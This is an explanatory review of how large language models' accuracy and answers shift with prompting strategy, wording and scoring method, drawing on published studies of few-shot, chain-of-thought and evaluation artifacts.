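# Prompt-strategy sensitivity in large language models: measuring it, what it costs, and how to weigh it against accuracy

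## Prompting strategies and what it means to be sensitive to them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers: the instructions, any solved examples, and the question itself. People can write very different prompts for the same question. They can ask for the answer outright, show a solved example first, or ask for the working before the result. Researchers call these general ways of presenting a task prompting strategies.

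The choice of prompting strategy can change how many questions a model gets right. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) tested Gemma-4-26B-A4B, an open model from Google, on 238 grade-school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset. With no solved examples and no request for reasoning, the model got 79.4% right. When the prompt included solved examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, the score fell to 68.1%, a drop of 27 problems, although the model had more help.

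Those percentages are accuracies, meaning the fraction of questions that a model answers correctly. Each answer scores one or zero, and the accuracy is the average score. Because a model returns text, a rule or program has to pick out the final answer before it can be scored, a step called answer extraction.

### One question under four prompts

A zero-shot prompt states the task and contains no solved example:

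> Solve the problem. Give only the final number.
>
> Problem: A library has 15 chairs. It gives away 6 and then buys 2 sets of 4. How many chairs does it have now?
>
> Answer:

The right answer is 17. Everything the model has to go on, apart from its training, is the instruction and the question.

A one-shot prompt adds a single solved example:

> Solve the problem. Give only the final number.
>
> Problem: A baker has 10 rolls. She sells 4 and then bakes 3 trays of 5. How many rolls does she have now?
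>
> Answer: 21
>
> Problem: A library has 15 chairs. It gives away 6 and then buys 2 sets of 4. How many chairs does it have now?
>
> Answer:

The example about the baker's rolls shows the form of a good answer, here a bare numeral with no unit or sentence around it, even though it contains no information about chairs. For some tasks, knowing what form the answer should take is most of the difficulty. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the case of someone who has to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash and cannot tell from the request which columns to include. Examples can also convey unintended patterns. Both problems above are solved by subtracting first and then adding a product, and a model might apply that pattern where it does not fit. Anthropic's current guide for users of its Claude models, *Prompting best practices*, recommends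 varied examples for this reason.

A few-shot prompt is the same thing with several solved examples.

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompts ask for written reasoning steps before the final answer, or show examples that contain them. The zero-shot version needs only one extra sentence:

> Solve the problem.
>
> Problem: A library has 15 chairs. It gives away 6 and then buys 2 sets of 4. How many chairs does it have now?
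>
> Answer: Let's think step by step.

A model typically goes on to write that 15 minus 6 leaves 9, that 2 sets of 4 make 8, and that the total is 17. The reply is longer, so it takes more time and money to produce, and the 17 appears among several other numbers.

A few-shot CoT prompt shows the reasoning instead of asking for it:

> Solve the problem.
>
> Problem: A baker has 10 rolls. She sells 4 and then bakes 3 trays of 5. How many rolls does she have now?
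>
> Answer: 10 − 4 leaves 6 rolls. 3 trays of 5 make 15. 6 + 15 = 21. The answer is 21.
>
> Problem: Omar has 20 stamps. He uses 8 and then gives 3 to each of 2 friends. How many stamps does he have left?
>
> Answer: 20 − 8 leaves 12 stamps. 2 × 3 = 6. 12 − 6 = 6. The answer is 6.
>
> Problem: A library has 15 chairs. It gives away 6 and then buys 2 sets of 4. How many chairs does it have now?
>
> Answer:

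The examples end with the phrase "The answer is", and a model that copies it puts its result in a predictable place. But someone has to write worked solutions for each new kind of task, and the model has to process them again with every question.

In a test of a thousand questions, only the last problem in each of these prompts would change. The rest is the template, the fixed wording and layout that each question goes into. Commercial and open-source software also uses templates. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida et al., 2024) reproduces one from a data-analysis project. Each time the program runs, it fills slots in the template with the user's query, some column names and a list of search results.

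One strategy can have any number of templates. Replacing "Problem" with "Question" in the first prompt produces a new template, but the prompt is still zero-shot. Researchers differ on what counts as a strategy and what counts as part of a template. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026), a study of how models handle words like "this" and "that", counts role-play and a prescribed answer format among its strategies. In the narrower and more common usage, a strategy is defined by the number of solved examples and the presence of reasoning, and a role or format instruction is part of the template.

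### Where the strategies came from

The terms zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot entered common use for prompts with GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2020. Until then, developers usually fine-tuned a model for each task, training it further on thousands of labelled examples, which changes its weights. Brown and colleagues left the weights unchanged and specified each task only in text. They illustrated the three settings with a translation task, which also appears in *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques. The zero-shot prompt is an instruction to translate English to French, followed by the word "cheese" and an arrow. The one-shot prompt adds "sea otter" and its French translation after the instruction. Few-shot prompts typically had 10 to 100 examples, as many as GPT-3 could take in at once. Brown and colleagues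 presented the three as different problem settings, graded by how much task-specific data each needs, and people began treating them as competing ways to write a prompt only later.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced CoT prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took an ordinary few-shot prompt and changed only the answers in its examples. In an example about Roger's tennis balls, the ordinary answer was "The answer is 11". The new answer first stated that Roger started with 5 balls, that 2 cans of 3 make 6, and that 5 and 6 make 11. They wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight for nearly all their arithmetic tests. Later that year, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step". They then extracted the answer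 with a second prompt, which contained the question, the model's reasoning, and an opening such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" for the model to complete. They named their method Zero-shot-CoT and the earlier one Few-shot-CoT.

### When the model reasons anyway

In 2022 a model given a direct question mostly gave a direct answer, so the contrast with CoT was fairly clear. It is less clear with reasoning models, which are trained to produce reasoning before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for any. Such a model may go through much the same process whether it gets the zero-shot prompt about the chairs or the CoT version. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, an older guide to its o-series of reasoning models, accordingly calls "think step by step" unnecessary and sometimes harmful, and advises users to try a prompt without examples first. Anthropic now presents a written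 request for reasoning as a fallback for when built-in reasoning is off.

Users cannot turn off reasoning on several current models. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 return an error if a request tries to disable it. Claude Sonnet 5 accepts such a request, and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts one except at the two highest settings for effort (how much work the model puts into a reply). Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 can still skip reasoning on an easy question, so a single "direct" test may mix answers produced with and without reasoning.

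Asking a model for only the answer does not reliably get only the answer either. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that many models write out their working even when told to give only the final answer and with any built-in reasoning mode turned off. They therefore distinguish requested direct answers from forced ones. To force an answer, the evaluator writes the first characters of the model's reply and cuts the model off a few tokens later, which leaves no room for written steps. Anthropic's models have not accepted replies begun by someone else since the Claude 4.6 generation, so the forced version is not available for them. A label such as "zero-shot" on a recent result is best read as a description of the prompt, and the evaluator has to report separately whether the model reasoned.

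### Three kinds of variation

Strategy sensitivity is how much a model's answers or accuracy change when only the prompting strategy changes, such as from the zero-shot prompt to the CoT prompt in the library chairs example. Wording sensitivity is how much they change when the strategy stays the same and only the template changes, such as when "Question" replaces "Problem". Run-to-run variation is how much they change when the identical prompt is sent again.

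The literature does not always separate sensitivity to wording from sensitivity to strategy. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, define sensitivity as how much a model's predictions vary across prompts with equivalent meaning, whether those prompts differ by a small rewording or use completely different strategies. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, consider only changes of wording, template and spelling that preserve the intent. Both papers provide formal measures. Strategies are hard to compare independently of wording because each one has to be written as a specific template. Manik and Wang used one standard set of templates and did not search for the best ones, so the gap they found for Gemma on GSM8K is between two particular prompts. Other templates for the same two strategies might have narrowed or widened it.

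Outputs vary between runs because a program ordinarily picks each token partly at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. Evaluators often remove this randomness by always taking the likeliest token, but Ariel and colleagues report that one provider's service still did not return exactly the same outputs. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, the study of "this" and "that", compared five strategies, with three runs for every combination of strategy, model and language. The differences between strategies were no larger than the fluctuations between runs, so a single run of each combination could have produced a ranking of strategies that reflected only chance.

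The definitions refer to "answers or accuracy" because a model's answers can change while its accuracy stays the same. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right under each of two prompts, but the 20 errors fall on different questions each time, 40 of its answers have changed. This change doesn't show up in the average, but a customer who got the right answer last week and a wrong one today will notice it.

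### Why deployers care

Anyone choosing a model is likely to start from published scores. Chatterjee and colleagues noted in 2024 that results on most existing benchmarks, including the widely used MMLU, came from a single prompt template. Buyers will use a different prompt, and if the model is sensitive to the difference, the published score will be a poor predictor of how well the model performs for them.

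A careful deployer therefore tests prompts on two sets of labelled questions (questions with known correct answers) from the actual job. The deployer uses the development set to choose a prompt and then tests that prompt on the held-out set, which played no part in the choice. Separate sets are needed because the best of ten prompts on the development set probably leads partly by luck, and only fresh questions can show how much.

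Even a good test covers only the prompt that the deployer tested, and prompts change. Tafreshipour and colleagues traced 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Developers made most of them while adding features. They documented only 21.9% of the 1,262 changes in commit messages, some of which were little more than "Tweak prompts". A prompt can also change unintentionally. Errica and colleagues describe a software library that assembles the prompt from the programmer's own definitions of categories. In their example, a slight rewording of one definition, such as an added article, is enough to change how GPT-3.5 classifies a question, and the programmer never sees the resulting prompt.

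Users of a chat product or search box write much of the prompt themselves, and some will paste in an example while others will type six words. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that users cannot always come up with the best prompt, and that no single prompt may be best for every model. They conclude that people will generally prefer the less sensitive of two models with similar scores. That seems right for a product with an open text box, but it applies less to a fixed internal pipeline in which one team controls every word.

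The prompt can also stay the same while the model changes. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), an account of one company's migrations, reports that proprietary models are retired and have to be replaced roughly every twelve months. It also describes model and prompt as coupled, because a prompt that suited the old model may be a poor one for judging the new model.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes a prompt instruction that became less effective when the model changed. Claude Fable 5.1 usually followed an instruction to answer directly without deliberating, but in Anthropic's tests the same instruction did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort and above. Reasoning counts toward the developer's limit on reply length, so an application with a tight limit that worked on the old model can now reach that limit before any answer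 appears. Anthropic advises customers to rerun their evaluations and review the prompts they carry over.

Few projects seem to revise or re-test their prompts when they change models. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined code changes that moved open-source projects off retired models and found that 8% of them changed prompts. Only 4.5% of the accompanying messages mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, though 11% of the changes added at least a line of checking code.

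## How a change of prompt changes the model's answer

A model's weights stay the same while it answers questions, so a new prompt can change an answer only by changing the numbers the model computes from the text. Researchers have traced some of the variation between prompts to effects in those numbers, such as a bias toward a label that appears too often in the solved examples. They know less about what happens when the whole prompting strategy changes.

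### From the prompt to the first token

Liu and Chu (2026) describe the path from prompt to output in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a vector can take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. Researchers call these intermediate vectors hidden states. After the last layer, the hidden state at the final position reflects the whole prompt, and the model uses it to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next.

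In the zero-shot prompt about the library chairs, 17 should come immediately after "Answer:", so the model has to do all the arithmetic inside its layers before it produces any text. Adding a solved example changes the hidden state from which the model predicts that first token, but the answer still comes immediately. With "Let's think step by step", the most likely next token is instead the start of a sentence, and 17 comes dozens of tokens later, when the input also includes the steps the model has just written. A few-shot CoT prompt has both effects.

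### Solved examples bring labels and biases

Solved examples can show the form of an answer and, in a classification task, which labels are allowed. If a prompt includes one film review marked "Negative" and another marked "Positive", the model is unlikely to label the next one "disappointing".

The model can also favour a label because of how often or where it appears in the examples. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify others. Changing only the order of the examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. This was partly due to majority-label bias, a tendency to give the most common label in the prompt, and partly due to recency bias, a tendency to repeat labels that come near the end. Recency bias could outweigh majority-label bias. After three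 positive examples and then one negative, the model called nearly 90% of the reviews negative, although half of them were positive.

These biases can make one-shot prompts worse than zero-shot prompts. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no example to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues traced such drops to the model repeating the topic of its only example. Zero-shot prompts can still be biased, because GPT-3 also favoured words common in its training text. It chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist" on DBPedia, where the topics are equally frequent.

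"Calibrate Before Use" measured the combined bias of a prompt by replacing the review to be classified with "N/A", a neutral input. With one example of each label in the prompt, GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. The paper's correction divides each label's probability by the probability it received for "N/A". Suppose a real review gets 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative". Dividing 0.58 by 0.618 gives 0.94, and dividing 0.42 by 0.382 gives 1.10, so the corrected answer is "Negative". The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, which suggests that much of the instability came from a simple shift in the probabilities and that the model could often tell the reviews apart.

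GPT-3 is now several generations old, and these biases seem to have weakened in text models. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models, includes a similar test with four labelled examples. Majority-label bias was smaller in the larger models and in those with instruction tuning (further training on requests and good responses). But it hasn't disappeared. *BiasICL* (2025) tested models that take both images and text, and found they diagnosed skin cancer or a collapsed lung more often as the share of positive cases among the examples rose. As a precaution, Manik and Wang balanced the correct answers in their multiple-choice examples across positions A to D.

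Examples also help less than they used to. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), higher-quality worked solutions generally outperformed the standard set of eight, but they gave recent models little or no advantage over a zero-shot prompt on two mathematics datasets.

### Written reasoning can correct an error or carry it forward

Once the model has written "15 minus 6 leaves 9", that 9 is part of the input for every later token. If it writes 8 instead, it will probably continue with 8 plus 8 and answer 16. The model can also correct the mistake in later steps, but not when the prompt requires an immediate answer.

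*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested both possibilities by giving 13 models the opening steps of solutions to 100 GSM8K problems, with and without a calculation error. The error lowered average accuracy from 96.4% to 78.4%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 95% to 39%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 98% to 99%. In one problem, the supplied steps gave the sum of 42 and 14 as 54. GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27, when the right answer was 28. In another, the steps gave 40 minus 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash labelled this a typo, replaced it with 33 and reached the right total.

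In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took reasoning that Gemma-2-9B had written for questions it answered correctly, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The harder the dataset was for the model, the more often the continuation ended in a wrong answer.

| Dataset | Gemma-2-9B's normal accuracy | Wrong answer after a corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
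| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu had changed numbers in GSM8K and statements in the other two datasets, so they also tested the missing combinations of error and dataset. Task difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error. False statements misled the model on only 6.5% of attempts on GSM8K, while changed numbers did so on 64.5% of attempts on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard.

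Asking for written steps should change little on an easy question, because the model can often reach the answer whatever the steps contain. The steps matter more on a hard question, so a CoT prompt can help or harm more. This inference rests on planted errors, which may be stranger than the mistakes models make on their own. Model size also matters, as Gemma 3 4B's collapse on easy arithmetic shows.

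The position of an error also seems to matter. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports that a wrong number in the last of four steps lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 51.69%, compared with 14.64% for one in the second step. Late errors leave less text in which to recover. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that an incorrect first step substantially lowered the accuracy of reasoning models. This is compatible with the first result because the altered number was the answer that the first step had already reached, so the error came late in the calculation even though it was early in the text.

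### Why uncertain answers flip

A biased label or a new opening sentence changes only some of a model's answers. A flip, meaning a question on which the answer changes with the prompt, is most likely where the model did not strongly favor one answer to begin with.

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.52 and option B 0.48, or odds of 1.08 to 1 on A. A new prompt lowers A's logit by 0.22 relative to B's. Softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities, so this shift cuts the odds by about a fifth, to 0.87 to 1. The probabilities become 0.47 and 0.53, and the answer changes to B. On a second question, the model gives A 0.95 and B 0.05, or odds of 19 to 1. The same shift lowers the odds to about 15 to 1 and A's probability to 0.94, so the answer is still A. A prompt would have to cut the odds by a factor of more than 19 to change this answer.

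Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, found the pattern this arithmetic predicts. They asked three open models questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, using 12 templates. For each question, they measured the model's confidence as the average probability of its top choice across the templates. They also computed PromptSensiScore, which measures how often the answer is right under one template and wrong under another. All three models were most confident on the questions with the lowest sensitivity.

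Zhuo and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is essentially a reflection of confidence. A correlation can't support so strong a conclusion, especially as part of this one is unavoidable: when the margin between a model's top two options is small, a small change is, almost by definition, enough to switch its answer. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) makes that point about a related test, in which the order of the answer options changed. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave different answers in 72% of pairs of orders when its top two options were closest, and in none when they were furthest apart.

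The margin still helps predict flips. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, measured it on clean French questions before adding typing errors or removing accents and apostrophes. In all six models they tested, correct answers turned wrong most often in the quarter of questions with the smallest margins. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found the same pattern when the order of options changed. In the median case, when a question that flips is paired with one that doesn't, the first has the smaller margin about 85% of the time. The paper does not establish whether uncertainty inside the model causes the flips.

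An answer the model gives confidently in one setting may still change in another. *Bits or permutations?* also tested the 0.6-billion-parameter model after rounding its weights to four bits, a common way to save memory. Even on the questions that the original model had answered with the widest margins, the rounded model's answers flipped in 51% of pairs of orders. Switching from a direct question to CoT doesn't change the weights, but it may disturb the answers by a similar amount. If so, a wide zero-shot margin would be weak evidence that an answer will stay the same under CoT.

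Confidence is also harder to interpret under CoT. Once a model has written that 9 and 8 make 17, it will give 17 a probability near one as the final answer, even if it was close to writing something else two steps earlier. A measure based on the answer token alone misses that uncertainty. Stability also does not imply correctness. Zhuo and colleagues looked at individual programming problems and found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct tended to stay wrong on those that were hard for it, whereas GPT-4o often solved such problems under some templates and failed under others.

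### A limit on how far a probability can move

Liu and Chu tried to explain where the shifts themselves come from. They compare two prompts with the same meaning. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that the prompts produce at some layer, and p₀ and p₁ the probabilities that the model then gives to the same next token, usually the correct option. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the model as a straight line near h₀:

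> log p₁ − log p₀ ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient, which records how quickly the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. The product of two vectors can never exceed the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and this gives an approximate upper bound:

> |log p₁ − log p₀| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The first factor on the right is the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes when the hidden state moves slightly. The second is the distance between the two prompts' hidden states. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the distance is 2, the log probability can change by at most about 0.2. An option with probability 0.52 could fall to 0.43 and lose, while one at 0.95 could fall only to 0.78 and would still win.

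Liu and Chu found that 11 language models with up to 4 billion parameters moved prompts with the same meaning further apart as they processed them, whereas an image classifier groups pictures of the same object together. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of two equivalent prompts grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not by enough to stop the bound from rising. Typing errors pushed the hidden states further apart than paraphrases did.

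They then compared the average bound with PromptSensiScore. The two rose together within each model family, but this is weak evidence because each family had only two or three sizes. They got more direct evidence by replacing one prompt's hidden state at a chosen layer with that of an equivalent prompt and letting the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the correct answer differed between the two prompts by an average of 2.49 before the replacement, a factor of about 12 in probability. A replacement three quarters of the way through the model reduced the difference to 0.73, a factor of about 2. Some reduction was to be expected, because the replacement makes the two computations more alike and leaves fewer layers in which they can diverge.

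The bound is an upper limit on how much the probability can change. If the hidden state moves in a direction that doesn't affect the output, the probability stays the same however far it moves. A high bound therefore allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one, and it can't show whether a new prompt will help or hurt. Liu and Chu also found that the template explained more of the variation in logits than the question did in most of their models. This variation doesn't necessarily change the answer, because a template that raises the logits of all the options equally has no effect on it.

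The argument is weaker still for a change of strategy. The straight-line approximation holds only when h₁ is close to h₀, and the error it ignores grows roughly with the square of the distance between them. Swapping one word for a synonym may keep them close enough, but adding three worked solutions probably doesn't. The bound also covers only the next token, which is a problem for CoT. After "Answer:" that token is the answer, but after "Let's think step by step" it is the first word of an explanation, so comparing the probability of 17 at those two points is almost no help in predicting which prompt will lead to 17. A theory of strategy sensitivity would have to account for the whole sequence of generated tokens. Liu and Chu list both higher-order terms and multi-step generation as future work.

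### Interactions between words

A change of prompt can also alter how the model reaches its final probability without changing the probability itself. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how the words of a question combine to produce the output, and whether those combinations stay the same when the template changes.

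Their method masks words in the question and its answer options, and records a score v for each masked version. The score is the log of the odds on the correct answer. For two words, such as "green" and "hand" in "He is a green hand" (a beginner), the interaction is the part of the score that appears only when both are present:

> I = v(both words) − v("green" only) − v("hand" only) + v(neither)

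If the four scores were 2.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the interaction would be 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.6. Larger groups of words follow the same pattern of adding and subtracting. Most interactions are close to zero, so Qin and colleagues keep only the strong ones. For each strong interaction, they divide its change between two templates by its average size under those templates, then average the results over interactions, questions and pairs of templates.

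One of their questions asks which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made a model switch from the correct answer, dogs, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" fell only slightly, from 0.6242 to 0.6076, for a score of 0.03 under the formula. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.5175 to −0.0594, which scores 2, the maximum, as any change of sign does.

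On this scale, the 50 open models ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the best score is far from zero, and in most cases where two templates produced the same answer, the majority of strong interactions still changed sign or at least doubled or halved. It is less clear whether this hidden instability matters to users. Scores tended to be higher for models whose answers changed more often, but a user who gets the same answer has no reason to object if the model reached it through a different combination of words.

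Qin and colleagues compared related models to see what lowers the score. Almost all instruction-tuned models scored lower than their base models, and larger models scored lower than smaller ones in the same series. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, scored higher than dense models of the same family. The difference remained when the number of active parameters was similar, so mixture-of-experts models do not seem to score higher simply because they use fewer parameters at a time. Qin and colleagues suspect that these models send the same question to different sub-networks when the template changes.

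Solved examples lowered the score too. For most models, the first example lowered it most, and further examples had less effect. Zhuo and colleagues had already seen this in the answers of four Qwen1.5 models. One example may be enough to establish the task and the form of the answer, which leaves the template less to influence. In all these comparisons, stability improved most for interactions among few words, which were already the most stable, while interactions among many words remained unstable.

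Zhao and colleagues found large swings in GPT-3, even with 16 examples, when they varied the examples and their order. Zhuo and colleagues kept the same examples and varied the text around them. The two findings are compatible because a fixed example can make a prompt less sensitive to its wording even if the choice of that example still matters a great deal.

### Wording tests and strategy tests

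Most of this evidence comes from prompts that differ within one strategy.

| Explanation | Tested by | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Label and recency bias | Zhao and colleagues | Examples, their order and the template; also the number of examples, including none |
| Errors carried through written steps | Jia and Mu; Aravindan and Kejriwal | One reasoning step |
| Low confidence | Zhuo and colleagues; Yu and colleagues | Template; spelling of the question |
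| Taylor bound | Liu and Chu | Wording and spelling |
| Interactions between words | Qin and colleagues | Wording and format, measured separately for prompts with and without examples |

Label bias is the only explanation tested directly across strategies, through the drop from zero-shot to one-shot on DBPedia. The tests of reasoning steps concern something that only CoT adds, but they don't compare it with a direct answer. The evidence for the other three explanations comes from changes of wording, spelling or format. The lower sensitivity scores that Qin and colleagues found with one example mean that one-shot prompts are less sensitive to their template, not that a user can switch from zero-shot to one-shot and expect the same answers.

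*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts on 14 models, each judging 160 syllogisms (short logical arguments) at three levels of randomness, for 6,720 cases in all. Zero-shot prompts succeeded where few-shot prompts failed in 786 cases, and the reverse happened in 546. The result therefore changed in 1,332 cases, or about 20%, although accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points. Some of those changes are probably run-to-run variation. Measuring each model's margin under the zero-shot prompt and checking whether it predicts the remaining changes would test whether the confidence explanation holds across strategies.

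## How the scoring method can exaggerate the differences

A model's measured accuracy under a prompt depends on both its replies and the program that scores them. If the program scores replies to one prompt more reliably than replies to another, the measured accuracies will differ even when the model reaches the right answer equally often. Some of the flips that researchers count are therefore scoring errors. Researchers disagree about how many, so it is hard to know whether a large gap between prompts reflects a weakness of the model.

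### Four ways to score an answer

Evaluators use log-likelihood scoring mainly for multiple-choice questions. They look up the probability that the model gives each option as a continuation of the prompt and treat the most probable option as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything. If an option is several tokens long, they add the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post about a popular ranking of open models, gives an example in which the most probable next token is "Zygote", but the model still earns the point because the correct letter is more probable than the other three.

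In pattern matching, a short program searches the model's written reply for an answer in the expected form, such as a letter on its own or whatever follows "The answer is", and compares it with the answer key. A reply of "Zygote" would score zero because it isn't in that form. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a test of this type, in which the model has to generate "A", "B", "C" or "D".

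A symbolic equivalence check, used for mathematics, extracts the answer, converts it into a mathematical expression and tests whether it equals the reference, so 1/2 and 0.5 both count. An LLM judge is a second language model that checks whether the reply matches the reference answer, given the question. It can accept "fifty years" for "50 years", which a word-by-word comparison would score as half right.

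The scoring method can change a model's score a great deal. Hugging Face tested LLaMA-65B on the same MMLU questions with three programs. The model scored 63.7% when it had to generate the letter, 63.6% when the program compared the probabilities of the four letters, and only 48.8% when the program compared the probabilities of the full options (letter and text). Falcon-40B fell much less, from 57.1% to 52.7%, so it was behind LLaMA-65B by the first method and ahead by the last. The prompts also differed slightly, for example in whether "Choices" came before the options, so the scoring method may not explain the whole gap.

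### A right answer in the wrong form

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the library chairs problem and scores the reply with a program that takes the first number as the answer. The zero-shot prompt asks for only the final number, the model replies "17", and the program marks it correct. Under the CoT prompt, the model replies "15 − 6 leaves 9. 2 sets of 4 make 8. 9 + 8 = 17." The program takes 15 as the answer and marks the reply wrong. The evaluator records a flip, although the model solved the problem both times.

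Taking the last number instead would fix this case, but the program would then wrongly read 2 from a reply that ends "The library now has 17 chairs, 2 more than it started with". Any such rule works better on some forms of reply than on others, and changing the prompt strategy changes the form of the replies.

Errors like these affected the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, for months. It included 1,324 hard mathematics problems, each preceded by five solved examples. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), models had to introduce the answer with "Final answer is" and finish with "I hope it is correct". The scoring program found no answer in a reply that ended with a boxed 5, and it treated 0.333333 as different from 1/3. In February 2025, Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models with a more flexible symbolic checker. The average score rose by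 4.66 percentage points, or 61 problems. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores because they usually put their answers in a box.

Every model on that leaderboard got the same kind of prompt, so the correction mainly changed comparisons between models. Scoring can distort comparisons between prompts for one model in the same way if one template leads to boxed answers and another to plain sentences.

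### The large effects of 2023 and 2024

Two studies from 2023 and 2024 reported very large effects of wording and layout. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only details such as punctuation, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats, but that was an extreme case. Across 53 tasks, with ten random formats for each, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points.

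Those figures come from log-likelihood scoring. Sclar and colleagues also tried exact prefix matching, which counts a reply as correct only if it begins with the expected answer. The median range rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Part of the increase probably came from replies that matched none of the valid options. For the four smaller open models, the correlation between a format's accuracy and its share of valid replies was between 0.64 and 0.96. So when a format scored badly, it was often because the model didn't give a recognizable answer.

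One of their examples, classifying the type of stereotype in a short passage, shows how much the scoring method can matter. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% under log-likelihood scoring but lowered it from 61.2% to 33.2% under prefix matching. The task has four possible labels, so 4.3% is far below the 25% that random guessing would give. The colons must have pushed the probabilities toward wrong labels, a bias much like those Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. A low score produced this way is poor evidence that the model could not do the task.

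Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions instead of changing their format. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, scoring about 6.5 million answers, and found that the ranking of the models depended on the wording. On one task from BIG-Bench Hard, T0pp ranked first of 11 models under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

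Mizrahi and colleagues scored the BIG-Bench tasks by exact string matching, a method they called somewhat strict but fair. On BIG-Bench Hard, they reduced the risk of format errors by adding an example of the expected answer format to every template. Chance may also have contributed to the largest reversals, because each template was tried on only 100 questions and T0pp's two rankings came from the pair of paraphrases that disagreed most.

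### The same models with a different scorer

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested whether such swings persist when the scoring method changes. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used six benchmarks, ranging from school science questions to competition mathematics, with 12 prompt templates for each. They took the model's most likely token at each step, which removes most run-to-run variation.

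On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers compared log-likelihood scoring with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. Log-likelihood scoring can go wrong with some of their templates. One tells the model to answer in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that obeys will begin with "I", so the probabilities of the letters A to D at that point may be a poor guide to its choice. Other templates number the options instead of lettering them.

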